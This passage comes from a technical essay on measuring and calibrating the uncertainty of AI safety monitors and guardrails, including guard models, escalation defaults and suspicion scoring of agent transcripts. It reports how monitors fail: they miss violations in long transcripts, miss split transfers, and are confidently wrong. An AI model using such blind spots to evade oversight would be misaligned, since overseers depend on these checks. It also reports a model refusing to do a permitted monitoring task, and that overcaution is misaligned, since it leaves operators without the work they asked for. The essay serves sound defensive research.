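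Neither area depends on whether an error is a miss or a false alarm. If the fourth verdict is a miss and the ninth a false alarm, swapping them changes nothing in the table. But the losses used earlier make a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

### The base-rate trap

If 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, a monitor that labels every action safe is wrong 100 times, so its selective risk at full coverage is 0.1%. The monitor in the opening example caught 80 of the 100 harmful actions but raised 999 false alarms, so it is wrong 1,019 times and its selective risk is 1.02%. By this measure, the monitor that catches nothing is about ten times better, and only that monitor would meet a guarantee that selective risk stays below 1%.

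The same thing happens with real data. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, trained models to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussions, where 9.6% of comments were toxic, and then ran them on comments from news sites, where about 2.5% were. The plain model's accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.3%, although labelling every news comment non-toxic would have been about 97.5% accurate. Its AUROC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores above a random non-toxic one, fell from 0.97 to 0.78.

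### Figures that show what a monitor does

Suppose that a monitor can now escalate, and that it sorts the same 100,000 actions as follows. The counts are again invented.

| | Allowed | Escalated | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Safe | 98,000 | 1,800 | 100 | 99,900 |
| Total | 98,010 | 1,850 | 140 | 100,000 |

Its coverage is 98.15% and its selective risk is 0.11%, still slightly worse than that of the monitor that labels everything safe. Five other figures are more informative:

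- The miss rate among decided cases is 10 of 50, or 20%.
- The false alarm rate among decided cases is 100 of 98,100, or 0.1%.
- The share of harmful actions that the monitor escalates is 50 of 100, or 50%.
- The escalation load is 1,850 actions, or 1.85% of the total.
- The end-to-end error depends on the reviewers. If they catch 90% of the harmful actions they receive and wrongly stop 2% of the safe ones, 15 of the 100 harmful actions get through and 136 safe actions end up blocked.

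The miss rate among decided cases is misleading unless it is reported with the share of cases escalated. If the monitor escalated the 40 harmful actions that it now blocks, it would decide only the 10 that it allows. Its miss rate would then be 100%, although no more harmful actions would get past it. The overall abstention rate of 1.85% is also misleading on its own, because it combines abstention on half of the harmful actions with abstention on 1.8% of the safe ones. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore sets separate limits on abstention for the two classes. For a monitor, the limit on safe actions would in effect control the workload from escalations.

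Kivlichan and colleagues measure the combined system directly. They send a fixed share α of comments to a simulated moderator who is always right, and use the model's label for the rest. Then

combined accuracy = model accuracy + α × review efficiency,

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed cases that the model would have got wrong. In the example above, assume that an escalated action would otherwise run. Review efficiency is then 50 of 1,850, or 2.7%, and a perfect reviewer raises accuracy from 99.84% to 99.89%. Over the same step, the share of harmful actions that run falls from 60% to 10%. Kivlichan and colleagues note that combined accuracy can look too good when one class is rare and prefer a version based on AUROC.

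They used these measures to compare two ways of filling the moderators' queue. One sends the comments with the highest toxicity probability *p*, and the other sends those with the highest *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is closest to 0.5. The second gave better combined AUROC for every model and review capacity they tried. On the Wikipedia data, switching to it helped more than any change of model. Both rankings use the same probability, so the gain required no second signal. The advantage in review efficiency disappeared once moderators reviewed a large share of comments, and it disappeared sooner on the news data, where toxicity was rarer. Like ranking by entropy, ranking by *p*(1 − *p*) treats misses and false alarms as equally serious.

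### The default for cases nobody resolves

Escalated cases sometimes get no answer because the reviewer is asleep or the stronger model times out, so the system needs a default. If nobody resolves any of the 1,850 escalated actions in the example, the result depends heavily on that default.

| Default | Harmful actions that run | Safe actions blocked | Actions on hold | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
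| Allow | 60 | 100 | 0 | 6,500 |
| Block | 10 | 1,900 | 0 | 10,500 |
| Wait | 10 | 100 | 1,850 | 1,500 plus the cost of delay |

Leaving unresolved cases out of the evaluation would give all three systems 10 misses and 100 false alarms. Allowing has a lower loss than blocking here because only 2.7% of the escalated actions are harmful, below the 4.8% at which the two options have equal loss. If a miss added 1,000 to the loss instead of 100, the total would be 60,500 for allowing and 19,500 for blocking. Waiting makes sense if an answer eventually comes. If a perfect review adds 2 per action, holding all 1,850 actions has a lower loss than allowing them as long as the delay adds less than about 0.70 per action. For an agent in the middle of a task, the delay also holds up every later step that depends on the action.

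According to OpenAI, Codex reports a reviewer's timeout separately from a denial and informs the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. It ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier for the company's coding agent that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent tries another approach. If it keeps attempting blocked actions, the user eventually gets a permission request. Anthropic warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the user's environment. The effective default in those cases is to allow the action, and a count of allowed and blocked actions wouldn't show how often that happened.

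### CorrectGuard

The most direct test of a separate uncertainty signal comes from Microsoft. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, study guardrails, which are models that flag harmful or manipulative text sent to an AI service. Privacy rules can prevent an operator from reading that text, so the operator sees the guardrail's verdicts without knowing which are wrong. CorrectGuard adds a second model, the correctness model, which receives the text *x* and the guardrail's verdict *ŷ* and estimates

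Pr(*y* = *ŷ* | *x*, *ŷ*),

the probability that the verdict is right. This is one minus the monitor uncertainty.

The researchers used 13 public datasets, each with between 400 and 6,000 examples. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), instructions hidden in material a model reads, attempts to extract information, and ordinary requests. In each round, they trained or prompted the correctness model on 12 datasets and tested it on the thirteenth, which simulates the move to unfamiliar traffic. They did this for three guardrails, and the results given here for each guardrail are averages over the datasets.

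| Guardrail | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 10% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 7% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 6% | 49% |

Some of the correctness models were versions of GPT-5.4 given ten labelled examples in the prompt. They were 8.5 to 25.8 percentage points more accurate at judging whether the guardrail was right than a rule that always trusts it. The gain was largest for Granite Guardian, the weakest guardrail. But these models returned only "correct" or "incorrect", with no probability to sort by. The risk-coverage results therefore come from smaller models: three fine-tuned language models and simple neural networks that take a numerical representation of the text as input.

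Without any ranking, AURC equals the guardrail's error rate, which was between 0.33 and 0.44 when the researchers pooled the datasets. The best correctness model for each guardrail reduced AURC to between 0.17 and 0.22. At an observed selective risk of 15%, meaning that 15% of the kept verdicts were wrong, the best operating points kept only 37.5% to 52.0% of the guardrails' verdicts and would send the rest to another checker. At 10%, they kept 23.8% to 36.1%. The researchers chose these points using the held-out results themselves, so an operator who had to fix a threshold in advance should expect to do somewhat worse.

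Results varied between datasets. For Qwen3Guard, the prompted models beat the always-trust rule on only six to eight of the 13 datasets. One fine-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B, was worse than that rule on average for both Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard. For Granite Guardian, two of the three prompted versions improved on 11 datasets but not on LLMail, a collection of attacks from a prompt-injection challenge, or OpenOrca, a collection of benign requests. The failure on OpenOrca matters because most real traffic is benign. A guardrail that raises few false alarms is right nearly every time on such data, so a correctness model has few errors to fix and many chances to introduce new ones.

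The mix of errors would also change in deployment. If one input in 1,000 were harmful, GPT-OSS-Safeguard's average error rates would produce 49 misses and about 6,000 false alarms per 100,000 inputs. A correctness model could then achieve a low AURC by recognising false alarms, even if it found none of the misses. Faulkner and colleagues don't report how many harmful inputs are among the verdicts they keep.

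The correctness models were better at ranking verdicts than at estimating the probability that a verdict was right. Their estimates differed from the observed accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend choosing thresholds from measured risk and coverage rather than interpreting the scores as probabilities. To use the scores in the cost rule, an operator would first need labelled cases from the same traffic, which the privacy rules make scarce.

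CorrectGuard tests text inputs more than agent actions. One of its datasets, InjecAgent, contains attacks on agents that use tools, but the guardrail still judges whether a text is an attack. It doesn't have to judge whether the user would accept an agent's action, such as deleting last year's backups when the user asked for more disk space.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies selective risk to tool calls, though only in a simulation. Coverage is the share of calls that run without further checks, and a failed call adds a loss between 0 and 1 according to its consequences. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.0105 when calls were ranked by probability of failure, 0.0059 when ranked by consequence, and 0.0053 when ranked by the product of the two. Probability of failure was therefore the least useful ranking. With equal computation and the same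 checks available, a rule that used only the probability of failure left harmful side effects in 14.75% of runs. The paper's own method, which also weighs consequences and whether an action is reversible, left them in 7.02% but completed slightly fewer tasks. The simulation assumes how well each check works, for example that human approval removes 96% of failures, so the figures compare routing rules under those assumptions.

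### Why real curves fall short of a perfect ordering

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines the selective-classification gap as the difference in accuracy between a perfect ordering and the classifier's actual ordering at the same coverage. With a perfect ordering, a classifier whose accuracy on all cases is *a* would be 100% accurate up to a coverage of *a*, and its accuracy at any higher coverage *c* would be *a*/*c*. For the ten verdicts, *a* is 0.8. At 50% coverage, a perfect ordering would give 100% accuracy and the monitor's ordering gave 80%, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

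Applied to CorrectGuard's results, the same formula implies that at a selective risk of 15%, a perfect ordering would keep 66% of verdicts for a guardrail with an error rate of 0.44 and 79% for one with an error rate of 0.33. The best real orderings kept 37.5% to 52.0%.

Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms. Applied to an action monitor, they are:

- Noise in the outcome. No monitor can know whether the old server will come back after this restart.
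- The limits of the classifier. A small model may misjudge an encoded script that a better one would read correctly.
- Ranking error. The monitor is more confident in some of its wrong verdicts than in some of its right ones.
- Sampling error. A small test set gives an imprecise curve, and harmful actions are usually the scarcest part of it.
- Imperfect training and changes in the data, such as a new tool that the monitor has never seen.

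Calibration does little to fix ranking error. If a correction lowers every confidence but keeps the cases in the same order, the system accepts the same cases at each coverage level and the curve stays the same. Temperature scaling is a standard correction that adjusts all confidences with a single parameter. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on images, it made the probabilities much more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it changed the order.

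If a monitor has one risk score, recalibration that preserves the order of its scores also preserves the order of its confidence among the actions it allows and among those it blocks. It can change the order between the two groups. Suppose the monitor allows one action at a risk of 0.10, with confidence 0.90, and blocks another at a risk of 0.85, with confidence 0.85. If recalibration changes the risks to 0.08 and 0.95, its confidence becomes 0.92 in the allow and 0.95 in the block. Recalibration can therefore improve how abstentions are divided between allow and block verdicts, but it can't separate the encoded scripts from the file edits that share their score.

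The gap widens when the data change. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly distorted images, and tested a cancer detector on scans from a hospital not included in its training data. In both cases the curve fell further below the perfect ordering because the classifiers assigned high confidence to many of their new errors. Rabanser and Papernot mainly used images in their experiments and counted all errors equally, leaving unequal weighting to future work.

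They also describe a test that can help decide whether a monitor needs a second signal, in which another model learns to predict the classifier's errors. If that model does no better than the classifier's own confidence, little ranking error remains and the extra model isn't worth adding. If it does better, the classifier's confidence leaves out useful information. Faulkner and colleagues run a similar test, but they treat the guardrails as black boxes that return only a yes or a no, so their baseline has no ranking. The improvement they found shows that a correctness model is better than a yes-or-no verdict alone. To show that it is better than a good risk score, they would have to compare it with the guardrails' own probabilities.

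## How a monitor's uncertainty is estimated, and how reliable stated confidence is

CorrectGuard gets its uncertainty signal from a separate model that judges the guardrail's verdicts. Other signals come from the monitor itself and differ in the access and added computation they require. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) sort 19 methods into four families: token probabilities, internal states, agreement between repeated outputs, and asking the model about its own answer. Their list omits another signal, distance from the training data.

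| Signal | What it needs | Extra cost per action | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A prompt that asks for it | A few words of output | Values cluster near the top and change with the wording |
| Probability of the verdict token | Access to token probabilities | Almost none | Too high, especially on unfamiliar input |
| Disagreement across samples or models | Repeated runs or a second model | Up to a full run for each opinion | Misses errors that every run or model shares |
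| Probe on internal activations | The model's weights and labelled examples | Very little after training | The right threshold moves when the prompts or data change |
| Distance from training data | A reference set of known actions | Little | Misses errors on actions that look familiar |

### How the signals work

Stated confidence is a number that the monitor writes next to its verdict, as in "unsafe, 80%". Operators can get it even from models they can reach only through a company's interface.

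The second method reads a number that the model computes anyway. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, convert the logits *z* of the two labels into a probability:

Pr(unsafe) = e^*z*(unsafe) / (e^*z*(unsafe) + e^*z*(safe)).

A softmax over only the "unsafe" and "safe" logits gives "unsafe" a score of 0.88 when the logits are 3 and 1. This formula ignores every other token. If a monitor assigns a probability of 0.6% to "unsafe", 0.2% to "safe", and nearly all the rest to the opening words of a refusal, the formula still returns 0.75.

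Many monitors write out their reasoning before the verdict. The verdict's probability then depends on that particular reasoning, so it can be near 1 in every run even if different runs reach different verdicts. Averaging the probabilities from several runs takes these differences in reasoning into account. If six of ten runs return "unsafe" and four return "safe", each with a probability of 0.99, the average probability of "unsafe" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598. Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one. They are also too few to work with the cut-off of 0.02 used earlier, because if a monitor returned "unsafe" in 2% of runs, ten runs would include no such verdict 82% of the time.

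Disagreement can also come from a second model, which either judges the action independently or reads the first model's answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) takes the latter approach and measures how unlikely each token of that answer is under the second model's predictions.

A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that takes the numbers inside one layer of the model as input. Researchers train it on cases where they know whether the model was right. Only two of the 19 methods in Bakman and colleagues' list need labelled data, and one is a probe.

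Distance methods turn each action into a list of numbers and measure how far it lies from known examples, such as its nearest neighbours. Wang and colleagues' method for handing a task to a stronger agent, described earlier, similarly compares an agent's activations with those from past successes and failures. A large distance indicates that little evidence supports the verdict, but the action may still be obviously harmless, as with a call to an unfamiliar weather service that is far from all the training data.

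These signals can be combined, and Bakman and colleagues found that even a simple average of several scores improved performance. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) feeds 14 estimators, including token probabilities, entropies and a self-check, into a regression model used to decide when to steer an agent. *TRACER* checks whole conversations for repeated loops and illogical tool use. Both measure the agent's uncertainty, not the monitor's.

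### Expected calibration error

Most studies of these signals report expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |share right − average confidence|.

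The following counts are invented.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.09. The monitor is right 80.9% of the time overall, so it could bring its ECE to zero by reporting 0.809 for every verdict, like the calibrated but useless checker described earlier.

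For a risk score, the expected calibration error (ECE) compares the average score in each bin with the share of actions in that bin that are harmful. It can be misleading when harmful actions are rare. In the opening example, a monitor flagged 1,079 of 100,000 actions, and 7.4% of those were harmful. Suppose it gives every flagged action a score of 0.5 and every other action the correct score of 0.0002. The flagged actions' scores are about 43 percentage points too high, but the ECE is below 0.005 because only about 1% of actions are flagged. A monitor's ECE should therefore be reported separately for scores around the cut-offs.

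ECE also depends on how researchers choose the bins. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the Brier score as an alternative without bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A model that is right with frequency *a* and always states *a* as its confidence gets a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). A model with the same accuracy can get a lower score only if its confidence differs between right and wrong answers.

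### A good order with the wrong values

If a monitor reports 99% confidence in every right verdict and 97% in every wrong one, a threshold of 98% would separate the errors completely. AUROC, here the chance that a random right verdict gets more confidence than a random wrong one, would be 1. But 97% is far too high as a probability of being right, because every verdict given that confidence is wrong.

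Probes can behave in much the same way. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) tested fixed probes in scenarios where a model had to choose an action. One probe on a Qwen model had an AUROC of 1.000 but a balanced accuracy of 0.500, the same as guessing, because all its scores fell on one side of its inherited threshold. Resetting the threshold with 12 labelled scenarios raised balanced accuracy to 0.972.

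An operator who moves a monitor to new work may not have those labelled cases. Bakman and colleagues chose thresholds meant to catch a given share of a model's wrong answers, then measured how far the actual share was from the target. With stated confidence from Llama-3-8B, the average gap was 17 percentage points when they set the threshold on the same trivia dataset and 28 points when they set it on maths problems. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures the spread across groups, had gaps of 3.5 and 7.3 points. Stated confidence likely did worse in part because models state only a few different values, so a threshold can't be set precisely. With GPT-4o-mini, the gaps for stated confidence were 8 and 14 points.

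### What stated confidence responds to

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The entropy of the token probabilities from a single run separated right from wrong answers much better. In tests of five models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token-level confidence. With some prompt wordings, the researchers' program couldn't read roughly 20–25% of the stated confidences. A monitor needs a default for such replies, just as it needs one for when a reviewer times out.

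*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions. In African languages, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two had about the same error. A threshold that works on English sessions may therefore fail when the user's instructions are in another language.

A reviewer would expect a monitor's confidence to fall if the monitor lost track of a script halfway through. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence follows a model's reasoning in this way. The study used small models that answer questions about images, comparing a base model with a version trained for better calibration.

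First they replaced parts of the written reasoning with different text. When they changed the final answer, the distribution of confidence stayed almost the same in 58–72% of cases for the base model and in 78–89% for the calibrated one. Next they hid increasing amounts of the reasoning from the model. Confidence fell slightly, but rose again when they hid all of it. Finally they looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", and measured confidence just before and just after each one. Confidence moved by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the base model and 49.0% for the calibrated one, and it did not fall systematically in either model.

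Calibration training had nevertheless worked by the usual measures. For the models with 4 billion parameters, it reduced average ECE across ten benchmarks from 0.432 to 0.116 and raised AUROC from 0.537 to 0.764. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each kind of question, without checking its reasoning on each one. Such confidence is still useful for routing. A monitor might learn that it often misreads encoded scripts and send them all to review. But it would be equally confident about an encoded script it had understood and one it had not. The study used small models and mostly maths questions, so larger monitors' confidence may respond more to their reasoning.

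### Stated confidence compared with token probability

Whether stated or token-level confidence is better depends partly on how researchers measure them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested 20 combinations of five open models and four question-answering datasets. They held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and calculated its token probability after different prompts.

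| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token probability ranked answers worse than stated confidence in one context and better in the other. Its average ECE hardly changed, even though its mean score rose from 0.149, which was mostly too low, to 0.732, which was too high in all 20 combinations. Changing the instruction had much more effect than moving where the answer began.

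A monitor's operator can avoid some of this by reading the token probability after the exact prompt that produced the verdict, and by setting a new threshold whenever the prompt changes. Even a small edit to the prompt's policy text could change the scores.

Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate. The models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for their own wrong answers. This is a reason to be cautious about asking a monitor to confirm its own verdict in a second step.

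### Frontier models

Larger models do better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, word-for-word recall of books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model chose one of four options and stated the probability it was right.

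Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367, and nearly all of its stated confidence values were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

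These scores combine accuracy with the quality of the confidence, and the constant-confidence formula helps separate the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. Always stating 82.7% confidence would have given it a Brier score of 0.143, and its varying confidence lowered that by 28%. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time. Always stating 70.5% would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer's varying confidence lowered that by about half. The volunteer's confidence was therefore considerably more informative than the model's, although their overall scores were almost equal. This result comes from one person, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

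GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort (lower scores are better).

Developers have since released newer models, but their reports seldom include calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. An operator who wants to use a new model's stated confidence will usually have to measure how reliable it is.

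### How far training improves stated confidence

Training can correct much of the overconfidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to answer factual questions and state a confidence *p*. The reward was 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability *q*, its expected reward is

*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*qp* − *p*²,

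which is highest when *p* = *q*. Stating the true probability is therefore the best policy, and the reward also increases with accuracy.

ECE fell from 0.383 before training to 0.049 after, while accuracy changed little, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors that were strongly overconfident, which Guo and colleagues define as a confidence above 0.7, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A constant confidence equal to the trained model's accuracy would have scored 0.230, so the model had learned more than how often it is right overall.

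Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. A probe decided which markers should trigger a search for more evidence. The system ran a search in 88.2% of cases where the model's answer was wrong, up from 15.1% before training. Of all the searches triggered, 83.2% were in such cases, but triggering searches at random would have achieved roughly 70%, because the model answered only 28.5% of questions correctly on average across six datasets.

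Even after training, stated confidence is less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones, when confidence was averaged over several runs that agreed.

The same study tested a hybrid of stated and token-level confidence. The model writes its confidence as a single digit after "0.", and the method averages all ten possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Each digit counts as the midpoint of its range, so a 0 counts as 0.05. The result is finer than the written digit, but it can't be lower than 0.05. If a monitor used this scale for its risk score, no action could score below the cut-off of 0.02, so the monitor could never allow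 one without review.

Another approach changes the confidence a model states without changing what it knows. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the model's accuracy from its activations, then adjusts the activations so that the stated confidence matches that estimate. An operator with access to the activations could also send the estimate directly to the router.

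Almost all of these results come from question answering, and the numbers may not carry over to judging actions. The models tested were often wrong, sometimes on most questions, while an action monitor working at a base rate of one in 1,000 may have to find a handful of misses among tens of thousands of correct "safe" verdicts. Factual questions also have reference answers, but there is none for whether an agent may transfer a customer list under an incomplete policy, so training on such cases would teach a monitor to predict the labeller's opinion. The sensitivity to wording is more likely to carry over, because it arises from how language models produce numbers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, lists calibrated uncertainty for safety monitors as an open research gap.

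### Guard models

The closest evidence comes from guard models, which classify requests and replies as safe or unsafe. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 datasets in 2024, taking the probability of the verdict token as the model's confidence. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for judging requests and 11.4% for judging replies. Several models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Even a model that classified accurately could be poorly calibrated. On jailbreak attempts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

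Liu and colleagues also gave the models a single space as input to see what each returns without any information. WildGuard rated it 99.5% likely to be safe, Llama-Guard 75.5% and one version of Aegis-Guard 29.4%. These starting points reflect each model's training and prompts, not the base rate of any particular deployment. Temperature scaling, tuned on one dataset and applied to the others, reduced average ECE by at most about three percentage points and made one model's calibration worse.

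Newer guard models still have this problem. In September 2026, Lek, Mălan and colleagues compared 12 existing guard models with their own, LLaDA-Guard, in *Safety Reconstructed*. The table below shows some of their averages over seven datasets. Negative log-likelihood, in the last column, is the average of −ln(probability given to the true label), and lower is better.

| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
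|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama-Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |

The log-likelihood figures in the last column show how heavily confident mistakes count. A wrong verdict given with 90% confidence adds 2.3 to the sum, and one with 99.99% confidence adds 9.2. NemoGuard and Llama-Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama-Guard 4's log-likelihood figure is more than three times as high, so it must have been nearly certain of some of its wrong verdicts. Lek and colleagues also counted the share of all examples that each model got wrong with over 90% confidence. That share was low for LLaDA-Guard and substantially higher for Qwen3Guard, which was the best at ranking unsafe text.

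Calibration error also varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Qwen3Guard's ECE ranged from 0.032 to 0.269, and LLaDA-Guard's from 0.019 to 0.160. Each model's worst ECE was about eight times its best, a much larger difference than the one between the two models' averages.

Unlike the others, LLaDA-Guard estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe, then compares the two. Its published probabilities assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. An operator who knows the base rate can correct them, though the result is only as good as the model's two estimates. For example, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the text is unsafe. If only one text in 1,000 is unsafe, the odds become 19 to 999, a probability of 1.9%, which is just below the cut-off for review in the running example.

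Context can also mislead guard models. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe reply with a safe request and with an unsafe one, and asked each model to judge the reply. The rate of "unsafe" verdicts was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe request for Qwen3Guard and 6 points higher for LLaDA-Guard. An action monitor has the same problem when an agent has read a malicious web page but is now doing something harmless.

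*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on individual tool calls, which is much closer to an action monitor's work than moderating text is. Qwen3Guard caught only 1.7% of the harmful calls in one of the three datasets. Good results on text, including good calibration, are therefore weak evidence of how the same model will do with actions.

Mou and colleagues also measured the average entropy of the tokens each model wrote. Trained guard models had much lower entropy than general-purpose models. Two of the guard models, ShieldAgent and the researchers' own TS-Guard, had the same underlying model. ShieldAgent's entropy was low throughout its output, while TS-Guard's was low mainly at the final verdict. On one dataset, ShieldAgent was right about 58% of the time and TS-Guard 95%. Because a poor guard model and a good one both had low entropy, a threshold chosen for one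 model can't simply be used for another. These results compare models, so they don't show whether a given model's entropy is higher when it is wrong.

### Suspicion scores on long transcripts

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors can still separate harmful from harmless runs when the transcript is long. An agent had to read a user's emails and repay the user's debts to friends. The researchers added harmless email and file searches until some transcripts exceeded 50,000 tokens, and inserted violations such as a payment to an address with one letter changed. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, rated how suspicious each transcript was, from 1 to 5.

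The main measure was the suspicion gap, the average score of harmful transcripts minus that of matching harmless ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was close to zero in transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens. In transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes gave harmless runs higher scores than harmful ones. Recalibration would not fix this, because the scores no longer distinguish the two groups.

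A two-stage method restored the gap to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. One model extracts the relevant facts from the transcript into a short list, and another judges the list. However, the researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, specifying what to look for. Some of the improvement may come from those prompts, which an operator wouldn't have for a new kind of attack.

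Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes gave no score. When the agent split a forbidden transfer into several smaller ones, the model often mistook the request to evaluate the transcript for a request for help with money laundering. It refused every time in transcripts up to 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of the time in longer ones. These refusals reflect the subject of the transcript rather than how difficult it was to judge, even though they look like abstention.

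Yang and colleagues also measured how far the lengthened transcripts had drifted from the originals, which provides a rough check on distance as a warning signal. In the longest transcripts, the similarity of the action sequences (where 1 means identical) fell to 0.43 for the changed payment addresses but stayed at 0.94 for the split transfers. The loss of separation was particularly severe for both. A distance signal based on the sequence of actions could have flagged the changed addresses as unfamiliar, but it would have missed the split transfers.

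### Errors made with high confidence

A monitor's most harmful error is to confidently label an unsafe action safe, because the action then runs and nobody reviews it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* argues that a model's own uncertainty signals inherently cannot detect such errors. If a monitor gives 1,000 "safe" verdicts with 99% confidence and 10 are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated on them, but its confidence is the same for all 1,000 and so cannot be used to identify the 10 errors.

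Repeated sampling can reveal a model's confident errors when its answers differ between runs, but not when the model makes the same error every time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which consistency-based detectors did worse than chance on such errors because they treated a repeated answer as a sign of reliability.

Reasoning seems to make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from models with their reasoning mode switched on or off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical in all ten comparisons. A high log-probability could even predict a correct answer with reasoning off and an error with it on. Most recent models reason before they answer, so an operator should test a signal in the mode the monitor will use.

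A different model may make different mistakes, but it can also make the same ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on difficult science questions and found that they shared some confident errors, choosing the same wrong option. The comparison was exploratory and covered only 46 questions, so it can't show how common such errors are.

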